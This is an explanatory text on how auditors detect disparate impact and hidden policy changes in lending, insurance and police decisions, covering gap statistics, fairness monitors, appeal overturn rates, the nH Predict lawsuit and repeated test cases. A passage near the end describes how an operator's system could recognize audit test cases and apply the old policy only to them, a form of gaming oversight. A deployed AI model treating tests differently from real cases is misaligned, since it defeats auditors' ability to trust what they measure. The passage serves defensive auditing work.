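An auditor can also compare groups within one organization, such as Black and white loan applicants. Both groups face the same software and staff, and a national event or new federal rule usually affects both, so if outcomes suddenly worsen for only one group, the decision policy may have changed. A rule has a disparate impact if it does not mention a protected group but produces a markedly worse outcome rate for that group. Statisticians measure disparate impact in several ways, which can give opposite answers.

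### Four measures of the same gap

Suppose a lender's approval rates are a = 90% for group A and b = 80% for group B. The lender then tightens its criteria, and a falls to 60% and b to 45%.

| Statistic | Formula | Before | After | The gap appears to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio | b / a | 0.89 | 0.75 | widen |
| Rate difference | a − b | 10 points | 15 points | widen |
| Denial ratio | (1 − b) / (1 − a) | 2.0 | 1.4 | narrow |
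| Odds ratio for denial | [(1 − b) / b] / [(1 − a) / a] | 2.25 | 1.83 | narrow |

The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is based on the approval ratio. Under the rule, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender met that standard before it tightened its criteria but not afterward. But someone who looked only at denials would see the ratio of group B's denial rate to group A's fall from 2 to 1.4.

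Both descriptions are accurate. When an organization approves nearly everyone, the approval ratio must be close to 1, while the denial ratio can be very large. As approvals become scarcer, the approval ratio can fall further below 1, and the denial ratio can't rise as far above it.

A lender can fall below the four-fifths line by tightening one rule for everyone. If both groups' credit scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising a common cutoff until group A's approvals fall from 90% to 60% would cut group B's from 80% to about 43%. The lender in the example approves slightly more of group B than that, so the new ratio is no evidence that it began to treat group B worse than group A at the same score. The ratio may still matter legally, because disparate impact concerns rules that apply equally to everyone.

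An auditor should choose the statistic before she sees the results and publish each group's approval rate alongside it. The rates of 60% and 45% show that approval fell for both groups, which none of the four statistics shows.

### Testing whether a gap has changed

To test whether a gap exists in one period, the analyst divides the rate difference by its standard error:

z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nₐ + 1/n_b)]

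Here p is the approval rate for both groups together, and nₐ and n_b are the numbers of applicants in each group. US courts have often looked for a difference of two or three standard errors. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 80% of the other passes the four-fifths rule, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, z = 6.3. With only 20 applicants in each group, approval rates of 60% and 45% fail the rule, even though chance could easily produce that gap (z = 0.95).

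Comparing the test results from two years is a mistake, because they depend on the number of applicants as well as the approval rates. Approval rates of 90% and 82% for two groups give z = 1.6 with 100 applicants per group and z = 5.2 with 1,000. A lender that grew tenfold would appear to have developed a significant gap, although its approval rates had stayed the same.

The right test compares the two gaps directly. For the approval ratio, it is

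z = [ln(b₂/a₂) − ln(b₁/a₁)] / √(v₁ + v₂)

where 1 and 2 mark the periods, and each v is (1 − a)/(nₐa) + (1 − b)/(n_b b) for that period. With 1,000 applicants per group in each period, the fall from 0.89 to 0.75 is 3.6 standard errors. The equivalent test for the denial ratio gives 3.0 standard errors in the opposite direction. From the same 4,000 decisions, an analyst could therefore report a highly significant widening or a highly significant narrowing. The changes in the rate difference (1.8 standard errors) and the odds ratio (1.3) fall short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

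The auditor can track a gap over time by plotting the chosen statistic monthly and applying the same control charts and CUSUMs as for a single rate. False alarms increase quickly with the number of groups and services, since five groups and 20 services already make 100 series.

### How gaps and policies can move separately

The Kitagawa method, which splits a change between two years into mix and rate effects, can also split a gap between two groups. The mix effect is then the part of the gap that arises because the groups send different kinds of requests, and the rate effect is the part due to the insurer denying the same kind of request at different rates for the two groups.

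The gap between two groups' denial rates can widen without any change in policy. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of easy requests and 25% of hard ones, regardless of group. If a quarter of group A's requests and half of group B's are hard, it denies 10% of A's requests and 15% of B's. If the hard share of B's requests then rises to three-quarters, B's denial rate rises to 20%, and the gap doubles from 5 points to 10.

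A policy can also change while the gap stays the same. In the next table, the insurer starts to deny group B's requests 5 points more often than group A's requests of the same kind, just as group B starts to send fewer hard requests.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests, group A | 25% | 25% |
| Hard requests, group B | 75% | 50% |
| Denial rates for group A, easy and hard | 5% and 25% | 5% and 25% |
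| Denial rates for group B, easy and hard | 5% and 25% | 10% and 30% |
| Overall denial rate, group A | 10% | 10% |
| Overall denial rate, group B | 20% | 20% |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Mix effect | 10 points | 5 points |
| Rate effect | 0 points | 5 points |

Neither group's overall denial rate changes, so an auditor needs counts by group and type of request to find the shift. A uniform tightening is easier to spot. If the insurer instead raised the denial rate by 10 points for every type of request in both groups, the gap would stay at 10 points, but both overall rates would rise.

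### Comparing people at equal risk

To make the split, an analyst must decide which features may define like cases. In *Empirical Approaches to Identify Systemic Discrimination in Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which police frisk everyone who enters or leaves public housing. The residents are mostly Black or Hispanic and are no more likely than other people to carry a weapon. An analyst who stratified by location would find no gap within any stratum, because police choose whom to frisk by location.

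Their alternative compares people with the same estimated risk. They trained a model on New York frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether a frisk would turn up a weapon, then applied it to about 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011. At every level of estimated risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people.

The researchers acknowledge that officers may have legitimate reasons other than the risk of a weapon, such as greater danger on a crowded train, although the gap remained when the analysis also adjusted for location. They also acknowledge that officers may have noticed things that nobody recorded, but this information would have had to be substantial to explain gaps that large.

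An auditor looking for a change could train the model on data from before the suspected date and not retrain it, since retraining could itself change the gap at equal risk. The approach is harder to apply to health insurance, because for most denied requests nobody establishes whether they met the coverage criteria.

### Outcome tests and threshold tests

An outcome test, associated with the economist Gary Becker, examines what happens after a decision. If approved borrowers from group B repay more often than approved borrowers from group A, the lender may have required more of group B. The test is attractive to outsiders because it needs no information about rejected applicants.

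The test has a weakness called inframarginality. The lender's cutoff is reflected in the outcomes of applicants who barely qualify, but the test averages over everyone approved, including people far above the cutoff. Two groups' averages can therefore differ even when the lender applies the same cutoff to both. In the invented example below, the lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

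| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 200 | Approve |
| 85% | 300 | 400 | Approve |
| 70% | 200 | 400 | Deny |

Approved borrowers repay 91% of the time in group A and 88% in group B. The outcome test suggests that the lender favors group B, although it applies the same cutoff to both.

Changes over time can be just as misleading. If the lender began to refuse half of group B's applicants with an 85% chance of repaying, the group's remaining approved applicants would repay 90% of the time. The two groups' repayment rates would move closer together, and the lender would appear to be getting fairer under the outcome test. The change would be visible in group B's approvals, which would fall from 600 to 400.

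Threshold tests combine decision rates with outcome rates. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel introduced the method in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017). It jointly estimates how risk varies within each group and the cutoff that decision-makers apply to that group. In lending, a stricter cutoff lowers approvals and raises repayment among the people approved, while a riskier pool of applicants lowers both. Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to decisions about whether to search drivers in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that inframarginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice.

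An approval rate and a repayment rate are not enough to determine both a cutoff and a whole risk distribution, so the threshold test assumes a family of curves for the distribution and a regular pattern in how risk varies between places. If the real distribution changed shape between two years, the test could show a change in the cutoff when there was none. Both tests are also slow to detect a change in lending, because defaults can take months or years to appear.

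### Inferred race and small groups

Many organizations do not record race. US lenders generally may not ask about it, with exceptions such as mortgages, so analysts often infer it from names and addresses. The usual method starts with each group's share of the people with a given surname, then uses Bayes' rule to update it based on where the person lives. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighborhood, someone there with that surname has a 75% chance of being Black.

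Sorting people by their most likely group usually makes the gap look smaller. Let p be the share of people placed in group B who really belong to it, and q the share of people placed in group A who really belong to B. If mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, then

measured gap = (p − q) × true gap

With p = 80% and q = 10%, the true gap of 10 points is measured as 7 points. After the tightening, the true approval rates are 60% and 45%, but the measured rates are 58.5% and 48%. The measured approval ratio is 0.82, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is 0.75.

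The method can also overstate the gap in approval rates. It tends to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods. If these applicants have higher incomes and are approved more often, the people it does classify as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole.

A change in classification can also mislead an auditor tracking a gap. If new census tables raised p − q from 0.7 to 0.85, the measured gap would grow from 7 points to 8.5 even if the true gap stayed at 10. The auditor should classify the whole series with one version of the tables.

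When a group is small, its approval rate can fall well below another group's by chance. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants in both groups and receives 40 applications a month from group B. Even if group A is so large that its rate hardly varies, group B's rate will fall below four-fifths of group A's in about 8% of months. The probability of at least one such month in a year is 62%. Pooling a year of data mostly solves this but delays detection. Merging several small groups gives faster answers, but a change that affected only one of them might not be visible in the combined rate.

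### Monitors that run alongside the system

Computer scientists have built monitors that update an estimate of a gap between groups after every decision. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses a bank's lending decisions to estimate the difference between two groups' average credit scores. The monitor tracks credit scores because lending changes them. A bank that gives eligible members of both groups an equal chance of a loan may lend more to people in the disadvantaged group who later default. Defaulting lowers their scores, so the gap can grow even though the bank's policy hasn't changed.

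The monitor cannot simply average past scores, since the true average keeps moving. It relies on a "change function", a known rule for how each event moves the group's average. In the example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so the average of a group of N people moves by 1/N. Let xₛ be the score seen at step s and Dₛ the total change in the average up to and including that step. The estimate at step t is

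Eₜ = (1/t) × Σ (xₛ − Dₛ₋₁) + Dₜ₋₁

where the sum covers steps 1 to t. The monitor first removes the known changes, so that every score becomes an estimate of the same starting average. It then averages these estimates and adds the changes back.

Each estimate has a confidence interval. For scores from 0 to c, the margin for one group is c × √(2 ln(4/δ) / t), where 1 − δ is the confidence level for the gap and t is the number of observations from that group. With scores from 0 to 10, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.6 points on either side with 10,000 observations per group and about 1.9 points with 1,000. In simulated lending, the estimates matched the true gap, and each update took about 3 microseconds.

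The guarantee applies at each point in time separately, so a regulator who checks after every loan would need a confidence sequence instead. The monitor requires each applicant's group and score, the bank's decision, and whether the borrower repaid. The lending version assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group, which is seldom true.

Henzinger and colleagues make no assumption about the bank's policy, so their monitor keeps working if the bank retrains its model without announcing it. For the same reason, the monitor cannot show whether the policy or the borrowers caused a change in the gap between groups.

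Later work relaxes some requirements and adds others. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers systems whose internal state the monitor can only partly observe, but it assumes that the process has settled into a steady state, which a policy change would disrupt. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) checks a single observed run of decisions and gives statistical error bounds.

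Monitors that estimate one fixed gap from all past data react slowly to a change. If a gap was 10 points for 10,000 decisions and 15 points for the next 1,000, the average over the whole run is only about 10.5.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* also mentions tools that alter a system's decisions to keep it fair. An operator that used such a tool to hold a gap steady could replace the underlying model without changing the gap.

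In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue that existing monitoring tools have serious shortcomings for decisions such as lending and hiring. They took a language for writing monitors and added operators for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of approval given an applicant's group. These operators make a fairness check shorter to write, but the auditor still needs access to the stream of decisions.

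### Police stops in Chicago

A monitored gap can shrink because the decisions have moved outside what is monitored. In 2015, the Chicago police agreed with the ACLU of Illinois to monitor pedestrian stops. Reported pedestrian stops fell from 600,000 that year to 100,000 in 2016, when the agreement took effect. Traffic stops, which the agreement did not cover, rose from fewer than 100,000 in 2015 to more than 600,000 in 2019.

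Most of the added traffic stops were for equipment and registration violations. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues combined pedestrian and traffic stops and calculated the rate per 1,000 adults for each race. By 2019, the combined rates for Black, Hispanic and white residents were close to those before the agreement. An auditor who followed only pedestrian stops would have seen a large and lasting improvement.

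The counts can't establish that commanders meant to replace one kind of stop with the other, but the similar volumes and the resemblance between the stops make it plausible. Hausman and Kronick also argued in a separate 2021 study that the agreement had this effect. Officers, not software, made these decisions, but an insurer could similarly move denials for one group's treatments from prior authorization to a stage that nobody monitors.

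### Legal weight in the United States

In US employment law, a plaintiff bringing a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act must show both a statistical gap and that a particular practice causes it. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

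Data can help assess whether a gap between groups is justified. In 2012, for example, Nashville police stopped Black drivers for violations such as broken taillights 82% more often than white drivers. The department said the stops prevented crime. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that stops fell by almost half between 2012 and 2017 while the crime rate barely changed.

Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact since Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal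 Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). These withdrawals matter especially under Title VI because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact regulations.

The change most relevant to automated lending is a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It took effect on July 21, 2026 and expressly removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that at least two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair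 lending pivot*.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate-impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that rescinding the regulation would leave the Fair Housing Act in force but shift its interpretation entirely to the courts.

For employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to take race into account. On this reading, disparities count only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

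National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, were still in effect in June 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

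The statistics therefore remain useful mainly to private plaintiffs and states. Plaintiffs must tie a disparity to a particular practice, and evidence of change over time may help them do so. A gap that opens in the month an employer installs new screening software, while the mix of applicants stays stable, points to the software more directly than a gap that has existed for years.

### Legal weight in Great Britain

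Group statistics have a firmer role in British law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The organization can defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants had to show a link between the test and the disadvantage, which statistics could help to establish, but did not have to explain the gap. If they showed this link, the employer could then try to justify the test.

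## What appeals, case reviews and repeated test cases add

Denial rates and gaps between groups don't show whether decisions were right. An appeal produces a second decision on the same case, but only when somebody contests the denial. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that end in a reversal, therefore doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong, although journalists and lawyers often treat it that way. An auditor can learn more by reviewing a random sample of decisions or submitting the same cases on two dates.

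### What a 95% overturn rate leaves open

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published appeal figures for post-acute care. They cover requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers that together had 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026). For skilled nursing facilities, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and insurers reversed the denial in 95% of those appeals.

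Out of every 10,000 nursing requests, the insurers denied about 1,200. Patients appealed 216 of these denials and won 205, so the insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials. Nobody appealed the other 984, so the share of all denials that would fail review could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 984 would have been upheld, to about 99%, if none would have been.

In general, if patients appeal a share q of denials and win a share v of the appeals, the share of all denials that would fail review lies between

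q × v and q × v + (1 − q)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − q, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A larger number of cases doesn't narrow it. The table applies the formula to all three types of facility, using KFF's appeal figures for the other two.

| Facility type | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed | Share that would fail review, no assumptions | Same, if unappealed cases were no stronger |
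|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17% to 99% | 17% to 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13% to 82% | 13% to 43% |
| Long-term acute care | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13% to 77% | 13% to 36% |

The last column assumes that patients who did not appeal would have won no more often than those who did, so the overturn rate becomes the upper limit. This assumption helps a lot for rehabilitation and long-term acute care but hardly at all for nursing.

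The inspector general concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were concerning. Henry goes further in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an American Medical Association article, writing that many patients who did not appeal denials of rehabilitation and long-term acute care would likely have received treatment if they had. But most patients who appealed those denials lost, so even if the others had equally strong cases, most of them would have lost too.

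The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the average rate of 18%, somewhere between about 17% and 99% of those denials would fail review, the same range as for all nursing denials. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of the nursing denials its members appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in the trade publication Becker's. For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG found overturn rates from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. An insurer can have a high rate because its first decisions are careless or because it readily reverses denials on appeal.

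These ranges are much too wide to reveal an unannounced policy change. To prove without assumptions that the share of bad nursing denials had risen since June 2024, an auditor would need a later range that starts above 99%.

### Why appealed denials differ from the rest

Patients choose whether to appeal, and those with strong cases have more reason to do so. That would make the overturn rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, says older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Some of them presumably have the greatest need for nursing care. If they rarely appeal, the overturn rate could be too low.

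The file can also change between the two decisions. The insurers' lobbying group AHIP objected that doctors' offices often supply information on appeal that was missing from the original request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Both decisions could then be right on the evidence available at the time. AHIP also pointed out that the inspector general's figures include denials for administrative reasons, such as a facility outside the insurer's network. AHIP's explanation is plausible for some reversals, but it gave no figure for how many. Yaver suggested requiring insurers to state a reason for every reversal, which would show how many the explanation covers.

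Insurers may also reverse a denial they still think was correct. When an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*. KFF notes that losing at that stage hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. If few patients appeal, reversing their denials may cost the insurer less than defending them.

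The prices of care fit this explanation. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term acute care. The overturn rates fall as the price rises, from 95% to 43% to 36%, as we would expect if insurers conceded more readily when it cost them less. Three types of facility are too few to establish this, and they also differ in their patients and coverage rules.

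The overturn rate can also change sharply when the insurer's initial decisions have not. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong. Patients appeal half of the wrong denials and win, and appeal 5% of the other 800 and lose. That makes 140 appeals, with an overturn rate of 71%. If hospitals then appealed every denial, the rate would fall to 20%, and an auditor might wrongly think the insurer had become more careful.

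A hospital that appeals almost all its denials would be useful to an auditor because few of them go unreviewed. If it appeals 90% of its denials and wins 60% of the appeals, between 54% and 64% of all its denials would be overturned on review, depending on the 10% it didn't appeal. Several years of such figures could show a real change in how the insurer treats that hospital's patients, as long as the insurer's willingness to concede appeals stayed the same.

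### The claim of a 90% error rate

The most widely repeated error rate for an insurer's software comes from appeals. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a naviHealth program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that posts presenting the lawsuit as news were circulating again in September 2026.

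Later in the same document, the plaintiffs base the figure on an overturn rate. They allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either in the insurer's internal process or by a federal administrative law judge. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They took this number from a KFF study of marketplace plans under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage. If both numbers applied to UnitedHealth's denials, patients would have overturned 0.18% of them, and the share that would fail review could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

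nH Predict predicts the length of a stay, so its errors are differences in days between the prediction and the care a patient needed. Even a true error rate for denials would not measure those errors, because staff can deny a request for reasons unrelated to the prediction and can approve care beyond it. To measure how often the program led to a wrong denial, an analyst would need case records that show its output, what the staff did with it and whether the patient met the coverage criteria.

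Overturn rates were also high before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the program. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients appealed from 2014 to 2016, though patients appealed only 1% of denials. The newer 95% rate for nursing facilities doesn't confirm the plaintiffs' figure either, because it comes from 19 insurers and concerns admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's insurer paid for about 19 days of care and then stopped.

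In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. It adds that the plaintiffs' reversal figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. It also disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

No court has ruled on the 90% figure, and the case may end without such a ruling. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and not on whether the program was accurate.

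In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on its nursing facility policies from January 2017 onward, not from July 2019 as the company had wanted (*Order*, 2026). The court held that the earlier documents were relevant because they could show whether the company changed its practices when it adopted the program. UnitedHealth does not have to produce documents on rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, because it submitted sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for them.

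The plaintiffs have not yet won permission to represent all affected members. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to ask for it and set December 6, 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order from September 18.

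### Reviewing a random sample

A random sample of denials avoids the bias from who chooses to appeal, because every denial has a known chance of selection, appealed or not. The inspector general used this method in a 2022 study of 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Investigators reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from the first week of June 2019 and estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). They also reviewed 250 refusals to pay for care already given and estimated that 18% of such refusals were wrong. In some cases, insurers had overlooked documents or applied medical criteria that Medicare does not allow.

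For a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error around 13% is about four points either way, which gives a range 8 points wide, from 9% to 17%. The appeal figures for nursing facilities cover far more denials but leave a range 82 points wide.

The 13% is also far below the overturn rates. The figures cover different periods and services, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that appealed denials differ from denials that are not appealed.

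To test for a policy shift, an auditor would draw one sample of case files from before the suspected date and another from after it. She would remove the dates, the original decisions and anything else that reveals the period, then mix the files and give them to the same reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers who expect the insurer to have become stricter may judge the later denials more harshly. Reviewers' standards can also drift, so comparing a review done in 2022 with one done in 2026 could mislead. The reviewers also need to apply one version of the coverage rules to every file, or the auditor may mistake a change in Medicare's rules for a change at the insurer.

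Suppose reviewers find that 13% of 250 cases denied in the earlier period and 22% of 250 denied in the later one met the rules. With the test used earlier for gaps between groups, the difference is 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Detecting a smaller shift requires more files. The auditor needs about 440 denials from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 20%.

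A sample of denials alone can still miss a shift. If an insurer doubles its denial rate from 5% to 10% and 13% of its denials are wrong in both years, samples from both years will show about the same error rate. But the number of wrong denials per 1,000 requests rises from 6.5 to 13. To detect this, the auditor has to multiply the share of wrong denials by the denial rate, or sample from all requests, including approved ones.

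Sampling all requests gives the better test. Reviewers first judge whether each request met the rules, without knowing what the insurer decided. The auditor then compares how often the insurer denied valid requests before and after the date. If it denied 3% of 900 valid requests before and 7% of 900 after, the difference is almost four standard errors. An increase in weak requests would not produce this result, because reviewers would have judged those requests invalid. The reviewers' judgments provide the measure of severity that published tables lack, although "valid" still covers both clear and borderline cases, which a scale with several grades would separate better.

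Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognize 90% of the wrong denials and mislabel 5% of the correct ones, a 10-point rise in the share of denials that are wrong will appear as a rise of 8.5 points. Having two reviewers read some of the same files shows how often they disagree.

Reviewers should also judge each file as it stood when the insurer made its decision, then again with any later documents. The difference between the two results would show how many reversals AHIP's explanation could account for. But case review is slow and expensive because it needs people with medical training.

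### Submitting the same cases twice

Case reviewers judge whether decisions were right. An auditor who only wants to know whether the policy changed can submit the same test cases on two dates and compare the decisions. Because the inputs are identical, a change in case mix cannot explain a difference in the results.

The comparison uses only the cases whose outcome changed. If b cases went from approval to denial and c went the other way, the test statistic is

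z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose a system denies 50 of 500 test cases in January and 70 of the same 500 in June, with 30 new denials and 10 new approvals. Dividing the difference between new denials and new approvals by the square root of their sum gives z = 20 / √40 = 3.2. Two separate samples of 500 real requests with the same denial rates would give z = 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Repeating the cases makes the test more sensitive because differences between cases no longer add noise.

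If software always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed answer proves that something changed. Language models and human reviewers are less consistent, so the auditor should submit every case several times on each date to measure how often answers vary without a policy change. She must also check whether the inputs have changed between dates. A test patient with a fixed date of birth gets older between January and June, and a lender may look up new data on the same applicant.

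Researchers have used repeated questions to detect changes in commercial language models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. In the first version of their paper, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all the numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The repeated questions had detected a change in behavior, but the apparent loss of skill came largely from the choice of numbers. An auditor who submitted only strong requests to an insurer could make a similar mistake, so a test set needs weak and borderline cases as well.

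Later studies compare whole distributions of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to Meta's original Llama models and to 31 commercial services offering them. Answers from 11 of the services differed from the original models' answers by more than chance would explain. The same test can compare one service's answers on two dates.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment, which some services disclose. The test averages these probabilities over repeated requests for a single word fragment. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It will also pick up changes that alter no decision, so an auditor could use it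 as a cheap daily check and run the full set of test cases only when it detects a change.

### When a test must involve a real person

Anyone with an account can put questions to a commercial language model, but a request for prior authorization needs an enrolled member, a provider and medical records, and a loan application needs an applicant with a credit history. Inventing these may be fraud, and in the United States lying on a loan application to a bank can be a federal crime. Real people can't provide a repeated test case by applying twice, because their health or finances will have changed in the meantime.

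A regulator could require the insurer to run stored, anonymized requests through a copy of its software. This avoids submitting false applications but tests only the software. To test the staff as well, the insurer would have to place old files in reviewers' ordinary queues without telling them which ones are tests. Airport security agencies do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners examine.

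An operator could also treat test cases differently from real ones. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. An insurer's system could recognize a test by the account that submitted it, the patient's lack of earlier claims, or a file it had seen before. It could then apply the old policy to tests and the new one to real cases. Tests could also keep getting decisions made under the old policy by accident, if the system detects a duplicate request and returns the earlier decision without a new review.

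The auditor can make tests harder to recognize by changing details that should not matter, such as the patient's name or the wording of a doctor's note, and by keeping some cases unused until the second date. Changing details means the inputs are no longer identical, but she can avoid biasing the comparison by creating many variants and assigning them to the two dates at random. She should also compare the test results with the outcomes of real requests. If the test results stay level while the denial rate for similar real requests doubles, either the real requests changed in ways not shown in the records or the system handles tests differently.

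### Version records and stored inputs

Much of this work would be unnecessary if operators kept a complete record of each decision. Ordinary case records would also need to include the exact input the software received, the software version, and the thresholds and medical guidelines in force. Analysts would then know when the version changed and could test for a shift in outcomes at those dates, instead of searching a series for change points.

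Stored inputs also let an analyst replay one period's requests through another period's software. Suppose the software sent 30% of requests to human reviewers in one year and 42% the next. If the old version would have sent 33% of the second year's requests, then changes in the cases account for 3 of the 12 points and the new version accounts for 9. A replay measures what the old software would have done with the new cases, which standardization and regression can only estimate. It therefore accounts for differences in severity that the published tables omit, provided the software received that information.

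A replay tests the software's part of the decision policy but not the staff's. To check the staff's part, an analyst would still have to compare reviewers' decisions on requests that received the same software output, and those requests may differ in ways only the reviewers could see.

The old version also has to remain available, which is difficult for an organization that rents a language model, because the provider may withdraw the model. If the software uses outside data, such as a credit file, the operator must store the data as it was at the time of the decision. An operator could also alter an old version before handing it over. To make such changes detectable, the operator could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each version on the day it goes into use. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.

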